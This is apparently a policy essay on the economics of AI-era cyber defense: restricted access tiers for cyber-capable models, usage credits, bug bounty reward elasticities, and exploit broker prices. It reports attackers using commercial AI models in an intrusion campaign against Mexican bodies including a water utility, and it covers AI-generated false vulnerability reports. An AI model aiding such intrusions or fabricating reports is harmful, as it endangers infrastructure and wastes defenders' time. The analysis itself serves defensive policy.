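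**Stolen accounts.** An attacker who cannot pass the checks can try to steal the account of someone who did. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that restricting a powerful model to a few defenders makes those defenders valuable targets. The risk also grows with each organization that joins. If Glasswing's roughly 200 members each gave 25 people access, there would be about 5,000 accounts. If each account had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99 percent. With 50 members, it would be about 71 percent.

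A program of this size should therefore plan for stolen accounts and limit how long a thief can use one. Anthropic already requires Defense Access users to replace the keys their software uses to access its models at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting these keys for that tier and require a phishing-resistant login method.

A security firm with approved access could let unapproved customers use the model through its own product. Anthropic prohibits this but lets approved firms sell finished work. Under one arrangement, the firm's staff run the model and review the results, and the customer never gives the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. This seems right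 for patches to a customer's own code, but less so for a list of flaws in a shared library, which an attacker could use against everyone else who runs the library.

Many attackers don't need a defender's account. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion campaign in 2025 and 2026 against Mexican government bodies, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Investigators found that the attacker used commercially available Claude and GPT models. Vetting can deny attackers only the extra capability that approved users get, so its value depends on how far ordinary models lag behind restricted ones.

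This also helps in judging OpenAI's decision to discount Blue but not Red. If a government employee misuses a half-price Blue account for private work, OpenAI mostly loses revenue. Red access is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but charging full price for it does little to keep attackers out, because computing can cost far less than an exploit sells for, as in the WordPress case. OpenAI's approval process provides the protection. OpenAI has not explained the price difference, but it may expect the specialist teams that need Red to pay full price, as the banks do in the example.

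### What a billion dollars of credit costs

Credits normally cost the giver less than their list price. Let *V* be the list price of all the credits on offer and *u* the share that recipients use. Let *c* be the developer's cost of supplying one dollar's worth of usage, and *r* the share of the usage that recipients would have bought at list price anyway. The program then costs the developer

*V* × *u* × [*r* + *c*(1 − *r*)].

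The developer loses the full price of usage that recipients would have bought anyway, and pays only for the computing on the rest. Suppose recipients use half of a $1 billion offer, would have bought 10 percent of that usage anyway, and cost OpenAI 30 cents per dollar of credits to serve. The credits would cost the company $185 million. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones. Training and technical support would add to the total. The cost would be higher if OpenAI had no spare computing capacity, because every free hour would displace a paying customer and *c*, the cost of serving each dollar of credits, would approach one dollar.

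The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI has not specified what discount the $1 billion represents. If OpenAI gives the access away, recipients get $1 billion in usage for free, but if it is counting the savings from a 50 percent discount, they would have to spend $1 billion of their own to get the full benefit.

Falling prices complicate the measurement further. In June 2026, Anthropic charged only 40 percent as much for Mythos 5 as it had for Mythos Preview, or $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. The price fell again with Mythos 5.2. Tokens that cost $100 million at the April price would cost $32 million at the November price, and the newer model is more capable. A funder comparing programs should therefore ask how much work the credits paid for.

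If OpenAI can provide $1 billion in useful computing for $185 million, the subsidy is an efficient way to help. But recipients who would not have paid list price presumably value the usage at less than that, and some may have no use for it.

### A water utility with two engineers

The Next Web's main criticism is that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". Suppose those engineers can spare ten hours a week between them for security, or 260 hours over six months. An AI model examines the utility's software and settings for $50 per reported problem. An engineer takes three hours to check each report. Half the reported problems are real, and fixing each real one without interrupting the water supply takes 20 hours.

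Reports therefore take an average of 13 hours each, and the engineers can handle 20 in six months. They fix ten problems. The computing costs $1,000, while the engineers' time, at $60 an hour, costs $15,600.

If the utility receives $100,000 in credits, the model could report 2,000 problems, but the engineers can still deal with only 20 and fix ten. The credits save the utility $1,000, compared with $500 under the government discount. Paying for another 260 hours of an engineer's time would double the number of repairs, at a cost of $15,600 plus another $1,000 for computing.

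Credits can achieve more than this if the utility uses them to save labor. Suppose the model also tests its own reports and drafts the repairs, which raises the computing cost to $250 per report but cuts checking to one hour and fixing to eleven. Each report then takes 6.5 hours on average, and the engineers can deal with 40 reports and fix 20 problems, using $10,000 in credits. A larger search can also help if the model ranks the results well, because the engineers can then spend their time on the most dangerous problems.

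Whether a real utility resembles the good case or the bad one depends on how far it can trust the model near its equipment. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many operators need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. A model may draft a sensible change to a pump controller, but someone has to know how a mistake would affect the water. Utilities also buy much of their software, so they often have to wait for the supplier's patch.

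On the other hand, a utility's alternative may be no security staff at all. *AI Guardrails #4*, from the engineering consultancy West Yost, notes that many smaller utilities have no security operations center, a team that watches for intrusions, and suggests that even imperfect AI analysis, used thoughtfully, might improve on that. This is plausible for sorting alerts, where a missed warning leaves the utility no worse off than before. It is less convincing for changes to working equipment.

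OpenAI has partly addressed the staffing problem through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies. The pilot combines Daybreak access with training and hands-on help. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how many organizations are in the first group.

A utility that builds its routine around free credits may not know what that routine costs until the credits run out. Forrester's *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* warns that security teams have little experience with usage-based pricing. It cites AT&T, whose daily consumption rose from 8 billion tokens to 27 billion within months, even though the cost per task fell by 90 percent.

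### Promote, manage or deny

In 2025, IAPS proposed three approaches to differential access: "promote access" for lower-risk capabilities, "manage access" for medium-risk ones, and "deny by default" for the riskiest. These offer a way to decide which capabilities a developer should restrict.

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out how a developer would choose among the approaches. The developer would first assess what the model can do for defenders and attackers, including what others could build on top of it. It would then set a specific goal, such as letting vulnerability researchers find flaws early, and rank possible recipients by how securely they could use the model and how much depends on them. Finally, it would select an approach and design the controls.

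The two criteria for ranking recipients often conflict. A large cloud provider scores well on both, but a rural water utility may matter greatly to the people it serves and still be unable to protect its own accounts. Giving the utility direct access could therefore help an attacker. One way to reduce this risk is to let a capable security firm use the model on the utility's behalf.

The 2026 programs cover all three approaches, and a model can move quickly from one to another. Glasswing began close to "deny by default", with about 50 organizations. By November, Anthropic was using "manage access" for Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher with a paid account could apply to use it for defensive work, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. Offering Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified government body comes close to "promote access", though only for governments.

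### The dispute over tiered access

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes these tiers and would let the market decide who gets access. It argues that the tiers let the developer or the government pick winners by deciding who gets the best tools, and that large, well-known firms tend to come first. In its view, smaller companies then wait, and firms spend money on lawyers and lobbyists to stay in favor. It also argues that restrictions mostly hold back defenders, since attackers can use capable open-weight models.

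The choice of Glasswing's first partners supports the charge that large firms come first, though favoring them can be reasonable when their software is widely used. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that repairs to such software benefit all defenders, including those who never use the model. Anthropic has since opened a route for individuals. Paperwork remains an obstacle, however. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access may have to show a security certificate, an annual report or a year-old paid bounty program, and a large company is much more likely to have one of these.

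R Street's alternative rests on an example in which a bank and an attacker have the same model. R Street argues that the bank has the advantage because it can examine its own source code directly. That is true of code the bank keeps private. With open-source software, both sides can read the same code, and the attacker can strike while the bank is still testing the fix. An open market also does nothing about externalities, because it gives the best tools to those willing to pay most, who may not be those whose failure would hurt other people most.

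Other critics think the programs restrict access well enough but do too little with the time this gives defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which is useful only if someone develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. Both worked on the IAPS proposal and support the idea behind the programs they criticize. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit hospitals and utilities, and send engineers to install them. They expect the market to be slow to help small operators, a fragmented group that security companies have little incentive to serve. One existing model is UPGRADE, a US health research program investing more than $40 million in automated tools that find and patch security flaws in hospital systems.

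Developers have moved in this direction since the essay appeared in June. OpenAI now offers training and more than 35 products and services through partners, and Anthropic is putting Mythos into security tools that defenders already use. These measures make a model easier to use, but someone still has to act on its output. In May, Anthropic reported that some open-source maintainers had asked it to send vulnerability reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. More credits to search for vulnerabilities would only have added to these maintainers' backlog.

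Subsidized access may also leave defenders dependent on one supplier. The Next Web observes that OpenAI's subsidy puts its models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. Forrester lists 20 security companies that build on OpenAI's models through Daybreak, so a utility that buys from two of them may still depend on a single AI developer. Defenders who depend on one developer can lose access, as happened in mid-2026 when a US export control order cut off every user of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. R Street reports that the government had wanted to keep the models from foreign nationals. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations with the government's approval.

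Having more than one supplier reduces this risk. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and can presumably switch between them faster than a small utility could. A funder can also require recipients to keep their test results, system maps and instructions in a form that works with other models. The work done under a six-month credit would then remain useful even if the recipient changed suppliers.

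The programs are also good marketing. OpenAI announced its $1 billion on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it classifies as having critical cyber capability. The Next Web notes that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them an interest in showing that powerful models come with safeguards. The help can still be valuable, as it is for the utilities in the pricing example, but a commercial motive gives a company more reason to publicize the size of an offer than to report low usage.

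The Next Web proposes judging OpenAI's program by whether the number of organizations using Daybreak grows from 2,000 to 20,000. That would be better than counting dollars, but it would still count a utility that opened an account and never fixed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic could allow a better assessment by publishing how much credit recipients used, how many recipients had already been paying customers, and how many repairs they installed.

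## What higher bug bounties buy

A bug bounty pays only for valid reports, whereas usage credits pay for a search even if it finds nothing. With a bounty, the sponsor does not need to vet researchers or measure their effort, and researchers bear the cost of failed searches. The effect of raising the reward depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities reported for a one percent change in the reward. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 10 percent raise brings in only 2 percent more vulnerabilities, and most of the extra money goes to people who would have reported their findings anyway.

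### Google's 2024 increase

In July 2024, Google made the first substantial increase since 2013 to the rewards in its main bounty program. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its lowest-priority products barely changed. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. All six worked at Google and used its internal records, which covered 957 bugs from 487 researchers. They compared these with 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programs whose posted rewards had not changed. They ended the main analysis in December 2024 because AI tools for bug hunting spread in 2025 and other companies changed their rewards.

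After the increase, the program received 48.3 vulnerabilities a month, up from 35.4. The average reward rose much faster, from $1,507 to $4,175. Google's monthly bill therefore went from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional vulnerability. That looks expensive, but the additional money also bought a better mix of vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerabilities | Change in monthly number | Change in average reward | Elasticity | 95% interval |
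|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Highest-impact tier | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High-merit reports | +211% | +157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The tier reflects how important the target is, and severity reflects what the attack can do. Google's reviewers give the merit label to reports of exceptional quality. The same vulnerability can count in several rows.

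The 7.24 estimate is based on very few cases. The published averages imply about six top-tier vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it, so a few lucky finds could change the estimate a lot. Google also redrew its product categories in the new price list, and some of the rise may come from reviewers putting more reports in the top tier.

The price change is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues used the average reward Google paid, which depends on both the mix of bugs and the price list. In the comparison programs, this average rose by 76 percent even though the posted rewards stayed the same. Dividing the top-tier increase by the 222 percent rise in the top posted reward instead gives an elasticity of about 4, which is still high. The interval for high-merit reports is too wide to tell whether their number grew faster than the reward.

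### Why hard bugs responded more

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to two types of researcher. Some come across a flaw while using Google's products. They need enough money to make writing it up worthwhile, but a larger reward does not lead them to more flaws. Others are professionals who choose what to search, and a top-tier target may take months of work that the old reward did not cover.

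The data fit this account. Researchers who had taken part before the increase found more top-tier flaws after it, while the share of bugs in ordinary Google products fell by half, which suggests that they shifted their effort toward the top tier. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more than earlier newcomers had.

The elasticity for severe bugs is low partly because of how severity is defined. A severe bug can affect a minor product whose reward barely rose, so researchers had little new incentive to find many of these bugs. The average reward for severe bugs also probably rose partly because more of them now affected top-tier targets. This makes the reward increase look larger than it was for any particular bug, and the elasticity look smaller.

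To check whether the raise caused the increase, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines in July. For top-tier vulnerabilities, the gap was 2.3 a month, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time if nothing had changed. For all vulnerabilities, the gap was 10.1 a month, with an interval from −8.0 to 28.2, so the test does not establish an overall effect.

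This test can separate a sudden jump from a steady trend, but it cannot rule out that another event in the same month caused the jump. It also suits bug hunting poorly, because a researcher who starts a difficult search in July may not report anything until October, and the gain would then look like part of the later trend. A separate test for a change in the trend's slope found no clear change.

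Google also launched a separate program for its cloud products in October, at similar rates. Without the cloud bugs, the overall increase disappears, though top-tier and high-merit reports still rise. Both tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier bugs. If so, a raise partly pays for a one-time clearance of old flaws, and results from its first six months would overstate what it will buy later.

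The elasticity of 0.21 for all vulnerabilities agrees with earlier work. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an estimate by Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng from more than 3,800 program-months on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations. Sridhar and Ng found a low elasticity for the median program and concluded that money was not researchers' main motive. A median program has few targets like Google's top tier, and an average over all its reports would hide a strong response among the rare, difficult ones. Both results can therefore be right, and both suggest that raising all bounties is poor value compared with raising those for the hardest and most important flaws.

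A funder should still be careful about applying Google's figures elsewhere. Wang and colleagues knew of no major competing program that raised its rewards during the study period. If the productive newcomers had left another company's program, that company lost some of what Google gained. A subsidy that raised every bounty at once would have to draw people from other work, so it would probably attract fewer. The data also don't show how many of the additional flaws Google's own engineers would have found anyway.

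### The race against attackers

Finding a flaw early prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang modeled the race between researchers and attackers in 2024. In their model, which Oyama and colleagues restate, a software maker first sets the bounty for a severe flaw, and then *n* expert researchers and *m* attackers decide how hard to search. Only the first valid report earns the bounty. The maker also notices and patches a flaw once an attacker uses it, so the race ends with either the first valid report or the first attack.

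Let α be each researcher's effort and μ each attacker's. An attacker's chance of arriving first is roughly the attacker's own effort divided by everyone else's, μ/[*n*α + (*m* − 1)μ]. The cost of searching rises with the square of effort. An attacker who weighs the expected gain against this cost chooses μ so that

*c* × μ × [*n*α + (*m* − 1)μ] = κ*W*,

where *c* measures how costly effort is, *W* is the profit from exploiting the flaw, and κ is slightly less than the probability that the flaw exists. A higher bounty raises the researchers' effort α. The right-hand side stays the same, so μ has to fall. Attackers search less because somebody else is now more likely to get there first, and the bounty reduces their success both directly and by discouraging them.

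That is the opposite of the harmful case in the earlier example of 100 vulnerabilities, where attackers responded to a subsidy by searching more. The difference depends on the model's assumption that *W* is fixed. If having fewer usable flaws raises the price of an exploit, attackers have more reason to search.

A bounty also helps only if defenders find the same flaws that attackers would. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which another party found fewer than 1 percent of known flaws within 90 days, and about 40 percent over 14 years. On those figures, a bounty rarely removes a flaw that an attacker would have found within weeks, but it can remove one that somebody would have used years later. The figures predate current AI models, which may make independent searchers more likely to find the same flaws.

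### Rules that burden only honest researchers

Bounty platforms have responded to low-quality reports by making all reports harder to submit. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first reward, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. Other platforms require a working demonstration of the flaw. These requirements do not burden attackers, who do not submit reports.

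Oyama and colleagues added this asymmetry to the race. Researchers take part only if they expect to earn more than the rules cost them. The software maker pays for triage in proportion to researchers' total effort, *n*α, and a parameter β sets the cost per unit of effort.

In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort still falls by 60 percent. The equations imply that attackers reach about 81 percent of severe flaws first, up from 58 percent. In the model's units of money, expected damage rises by 3.6 and bounty payments fall by 2.4, so the maker is 1.2 worse off before counting triage.

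The maker also pays triage costs on 5.6 fewer units of search effort. These savings equal the added damage when β is about 1.18/5.58, or 0.211, so the rules lower the maker's total cost only when β is above that level. With β at 0.40, for example, the total falls from 16.80 to 15.75.

The threshold changes with the model's assumptions and is not a price per report that a company could look up. Attackers win most races in the example, whereas studies find that they exploit only a few percent of published vulnerabilities. Reducing attackers' profits to make their success more realistic lowers the threshold to between 0.03 and 0.20, which favors the rules. But a maker that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the rules in the main example, because it can discourage excess reports by paying less. The model's largest omission is worthless reports, which the rules are meant to stop.

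Oyama and colleagues offer a test that works with a company's own records. The rules have certainly helped if they save more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. For a company that loses two such reports a year and would lose $1 million in a breach, that means saving more than $2 million a year. Smaller savings could still be enough, because attackers would not have found every unreported flaw. The platform may not notice any harm, because the remaining researchers each win more often, which improves its figures per researcher.

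### Paying for false reports

The curl project had the problem that these rules address. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project began a bounty in 2019 with money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, says the bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,200 each. More than 15 percent of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5 percent in 2025 as people submitted plausible flaws that AI had invented. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

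Google's open-source program, one of the two comparison programs in the study by Wang and colleagues, had similar trouble. It stopped accepting product vulnerability reports after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports* says Google's next update will come in the first quarter of 2027.

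Lowering the reward is a weak defense against false reports because it discourages experts before it discourages spammers. In 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty cut its reward for a medium-severity flaw from $1,843 to $297. For a spammer who can generate a report for $1 and has a 1 percent chance of being paid, the expected profit would fall from about $17 to $2 a report, so it would still make sense to send thousands. An expert who needs 20 hours to find and document a real flaw would go from earning $92 an hour to less than $15, and might well stop.

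A $20 deposit that the platform keeps only for spam works better. Spammers would lose money even at the old reward, and experts would get their deposits back. However, distinguishing spam from an honest mistake is difficult. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because international payments and disputes would create more work, and some people with real findings would be unable or unwilling to pay.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now pays researchers according to their record. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), it cut public rewards by at least half from July 27. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 instead of $20,000 to $30,000 or more, but invited researchers can earn $30,000 and up. Google's results support concentrating money on a small group of professionals, but they also suggest a risk, because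 some of Google's most productive researchers were newcomers, who would start at GitHub's lower rate.

### Paying for more valid reports than anyone can fix

curl's false reports largely disappeared within weeks, and a different problem replaced them. On March 1, 2026, curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced. By April, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 percent. Together, these figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025, when curl was paying for them. Around 43 percent of reports described other genuine bugs that were not vulnerabilities, so fewer than half were worthless.

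The end of the bounty probably removed some spam, but it cannot explain the rise in valid reports. Maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. The more likely cause is better AI models, which almost every reporter now seems to use. Elasticities from 2024 measure how people respond to higher bounties when searching takes skilled labor, so we can learn little from them about a market where searching has become so easy that many people do it for credit, practice or an employer.

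Anthropic is one such employer. In September, an employee used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. curl moved its next release up to October 14, and that release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities. A $10,000 bounty would have added little, because Anthropic was already paying for the search.

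A project, like the water utility with two engineers, can receive more reports than it has time to act on. Filters and deposits do not solve this problem, because the reports are true. HackerOne (2026) cited this imbalance as its reason for pausing new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty on March 27. The fund had paid 80 percent of each reward to whoever found the flaw and 20 percent to the project that fixed it, a split that made more sense when finding flaws was harder than fixing them.

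When payments on older reports resumed, the rates had fallen. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reported cuts of more than 75 percent for critical flaws. nostr.ae, which quotes the story, gives the new reward as $2,257, down from $9,250. Lower rates are reasonable when valid reports are plentiful, but they are harder to defend for work that researchers had already done. At least one person who had reported a flaw months earlier received the reduced rate, and researchers who expect such treatment will put less trust in what a fund promises next time.

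Google changed its rewards more selectively in spring 2026. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google's Android program now favors flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. The top Android reward, for taking lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the user, rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. Some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of what they were, although a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. SecurityWeek also reports that Google expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. These changes fit the evidence from Google's 2024 increase, because they shift money toward flaws that still take scarce skill to find.

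A sponsor can also pay for parts of the repair. Stenberg asks reporters for a short test that reproduces the flaw and a proposed patch, and finds even a partly correct patch useful. AI has made both easier to produce, so a bounty could withhold some of the reward until the finder supplies them. Someone who knows the project still has to check the patch.

curl's maintainers eventually limited the work directly. They took no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes the month as a great relief and knew of no serious incident, though it was too early to rule one out. The backlog he feared did not appear, as only seven reports arrived in the first week of August, one of them a confirmed vulnerability.

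The relief did not last. Since October 26, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that attackers, who can also read these reports, will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. Researchers still report more serious flaws privately, but these account for fewer than a tenth of recent submissions.

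## What exploit brokers' prices show

Someone who finds a serious flaw can often earn more by selling it to an exploit broker than by claiming a bug bounty. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million. Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it knows of no larger payout in any bounty program and that bonuses can more than double the sum. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense was already advertising payouts of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, according to SC Media.

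Exploit brokers buy something different from a reported bug, and most of the prices they publish are offers that sellers may never have accepted. A funder therefore needs care in reading rising prices as a sign that defense is working, or in treating them as the amount needed to outbid attackers.

### What a broker buys

A bounty sponsor values an exploit only as proof that a flaw needs repair, while a broker's customer wants to get into devices and keep getting in. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), the highest prices go to exploits that chain several flaws, work remotely, need no action by the victim, run reliably on current versions and are hard to detect.

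The exploit also has to stay secret. eWeek's *Demand for Zero-Day Flaws Drives Bug Bounties to Exceed $1 Million* notes that a software maker can fix the flaw at any time and leave the buyer with little of value. Buyers also usually cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, compares the trade to ordering a rock without being able to say which one.

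Brokers reduce both risks by testing the exploit and spreading out the payments. The best public evidence comes from the case of Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, an American company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold eight stolen tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes his contracts, which generally provided for one payment once the buyer confirmed that the code worked and more if it kept working. One contract, for $500,000, provided for $300,000 at first and two later payments of $100,000 each. In another, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

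Suppose the two later payments in the $500,000 contract, $100,000 each, depend on the exploit still working. If the exploit has a 90 percent chance of surviving each interval between payments, the seller can expect $300,000 + $90,000 + $81,000, or $471,000. If the chance falls to 50 percent, the expected total is $375,000. Sellers' expected earnings can therefore fall while a broker's advertised prices stay the same.

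Exclusivity is harder to enforce. Williams kept selling even after he found that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury concluded that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user.

### Sales, contracts and advertised offers

Court records and leaked contracts are the strongest evidence of prices because they show what particular parties agreed to or paid. Reporting by named journalists is the next strongest, followed by advertised offers and then anonymous sellers' asking prices.

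| Product | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight exploit components sold to Operation Zero, 2022–2025 | More than $4 million promised, more than $1.3 million paid | Court records |
| Adobe Reader exploit sold to Hacking Team, 2014–2015 | $80,500 agreed, $100,000 asked | Leaked emails |
| Access to one iPhone for the FBI, 2016 | $900,000 paid | Newspaper report |
| iPhone exploit wanted by Crowdfense, 2024 | $5 million to $7 million | Advertised offer |
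| Complete attack on a phone wanted by Operation Zero, 2023 | Up to $20 million | Advertised offer |
| WordPress exploit, May 2026 | $105,000 | Anonymous asking price |

Hacking Team was an Italian surveillance company whose emails leaked in 2015. Vlad Tsyrklevich used them for *Hacking Team: A Zero-Day Market Case Study* (2015), which also describes how the company bargained the price of a Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000. The *Washington Post* reported the FBI payment in a 2021 investigation. The seller was Azimuth, which later became part of Trenchant, the company Williams stole from.

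Comparing the roughly $162,500 per tool that Williams received ($1.3 million for eight) with Operation Zero's offer of $20 million exaggerates the gap. The offer was for a complete attack on a phone, while the Department of Justice describes the stolen goods as exploit "components" in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The $1.3 million also includes only upfront payments, and the contracts promised an average of more than $500,000 per tool. One contract, signed in December 2023, promised $2 million, which matched a price Operation Zero had advertised that September. The broker was therefore willing to put an advertised price into a contract, though the court papers don't show how much of the $2 million it paid.

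Williams may also have been in a weak position to bargain. He was selling stolen goods under a false name and could hardly sue a buyer who didn't pay. His employer's losses were much larger than his income. Williams told the FBI that two of the tools alone had cost Trenchant about $35 million, and prosecutors asked for that amount. The court set total restitution at $11.3 million, according to Zero Day. None of these sums is a market price, since a company can earn revenue from the same tool several times.

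Advertised offers can also be lower than what brokers actually pay. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that rivals such as Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed because they had not updated them, SecurityWeek reported. He had an interest in making his own offer look normal, but outdated lists do make it harder to compare prices across years. Crowdfense's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Part of the increase may reflect a different product, because the $9 million was specifically for an attack that arrives by text message and needs no action by the victim.

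### Why a higher price does not prove that defense works

Many people in the industry say exploit prices are rising because Apple and Google have made their phones harder to break into, so each exploit takes longer to build and sellers want more money. Pesoli and colleagues cite several who said this when Crowdfense raised its offers in 2024. Better security is probably part of the reason, but greater demand would also raise prices.

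At the start of 2019, the broker Zerodium raised its offer for an iPhone attack that needs one click by the victim from $1 million to $1.5 million. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* quotes an explanation that mentions both growing demand and harder targets, and Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* suggests that governments were encountering more locked phones. By September, Zerodium had cut the price back to $1 million. According to 9to5Mac (2019), its founder said iPhone exploits had flooded the market because so many researchers had started working on them full time. High prices may have attracted some of those researchers.

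A small model shows why the price alone cannot settle the matter. Let *P* be the price of an exploit in millions of dollars. Buyers want 14 − 2*P* exploits a year, and sellers supply 2*P* − 2. The two are equal at a price of $4 million, with six sales. Now let one side change by four exploits at every price:

| What changes | Price | Exploits sold per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 million | 6 |
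| Better security reduces supply | $5 million | 4 |
| Buyers want more | $5 million | 8 |
| AI increases supply | $3 million | 8 |
| Buyers want fewer | $3 million | 4 |

A broker's price for an exploit can rise to $5 million or fall to $3 million whether attackers are using more tools or fewer. Sales figures would let us tell which is happening, but brokers don't publish them. Even sales figures could mislead, because a government with a good AI model can now build its own exploits, and so buy fewer while attacking just as much.

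Better defense can also directly raise demand for exploits. When Apple released a new version of its iPhone software in 2015, half of all users installed it in just over three days. The security researcher Robert Graham told eWeek that this forced intelligence agencies to scramble for new exploits to replace the ones the update had blocked. More sales in such a period would suggest that defenders were blocking exploits quickly.

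The price per month of access would be a better measure than the price per exploit. An exploit that costs $2.4 million and works for 24 months gives access for $100,000 a month. If faster repairs cut its working life to six months and its price halves to $1.2 million, access costs $200,000 a month, twice as much as before. An observer who saw only the exploit's price would think attacks had become cheaper.

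### Prices since AI began finding flaws

Most of the price changes that brokers advertised in 2025 were increases. TechCrunch reported in March that Operation Zero would pay up to $4 million for a complete attack on users of the messaging app Telegram, and in August that a new broker, Advanced Security Solutions, was offering up to $20 million for a way into any smartphone. The United States sanctioned both firms in February 2026. Offers from a new company seeking attention are poor evidence of what exploits sell for, but they don't indicate that prices collapsed.

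The evidence for 2026 is mainly isolated asking prices and anecdotes. In May, an anonymous seller asked $105,000 for an exploit against WordPress's core software, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). That is close to the $100,000 Zerodium normally offered for such an exploit in 2021. Nobody has confirmed that the May exploit worked or that anyone bought it, so the similarity in price could be a coincidence.

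Exploit developers describe a different change. D'Antoine, whose firm Margin Research works in offensive security, calls an exploit a "half-day" if it targets software that AI models search heavily. The software's maker doesn't yet know of the flaw, but the buyer must assume that someone else will find it soon. D'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few. Searchlight Cyber's *New Age of Collisions* (2026) reports several cases of AI shortening an exploit's life. The firm used AI to study cPanel, a program for managing websites, and found that attackers had already been exploiting one of the program's flaws for two months.

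If these accounts are typical, the price of an exploit should fall, because each exploit gives the buyer fewer months of access. Attackers gain if the cost of making a replacement falls faster than the life of an exploit, but a price list can't show whether it does.

### What the $25 WordPress exploit cost

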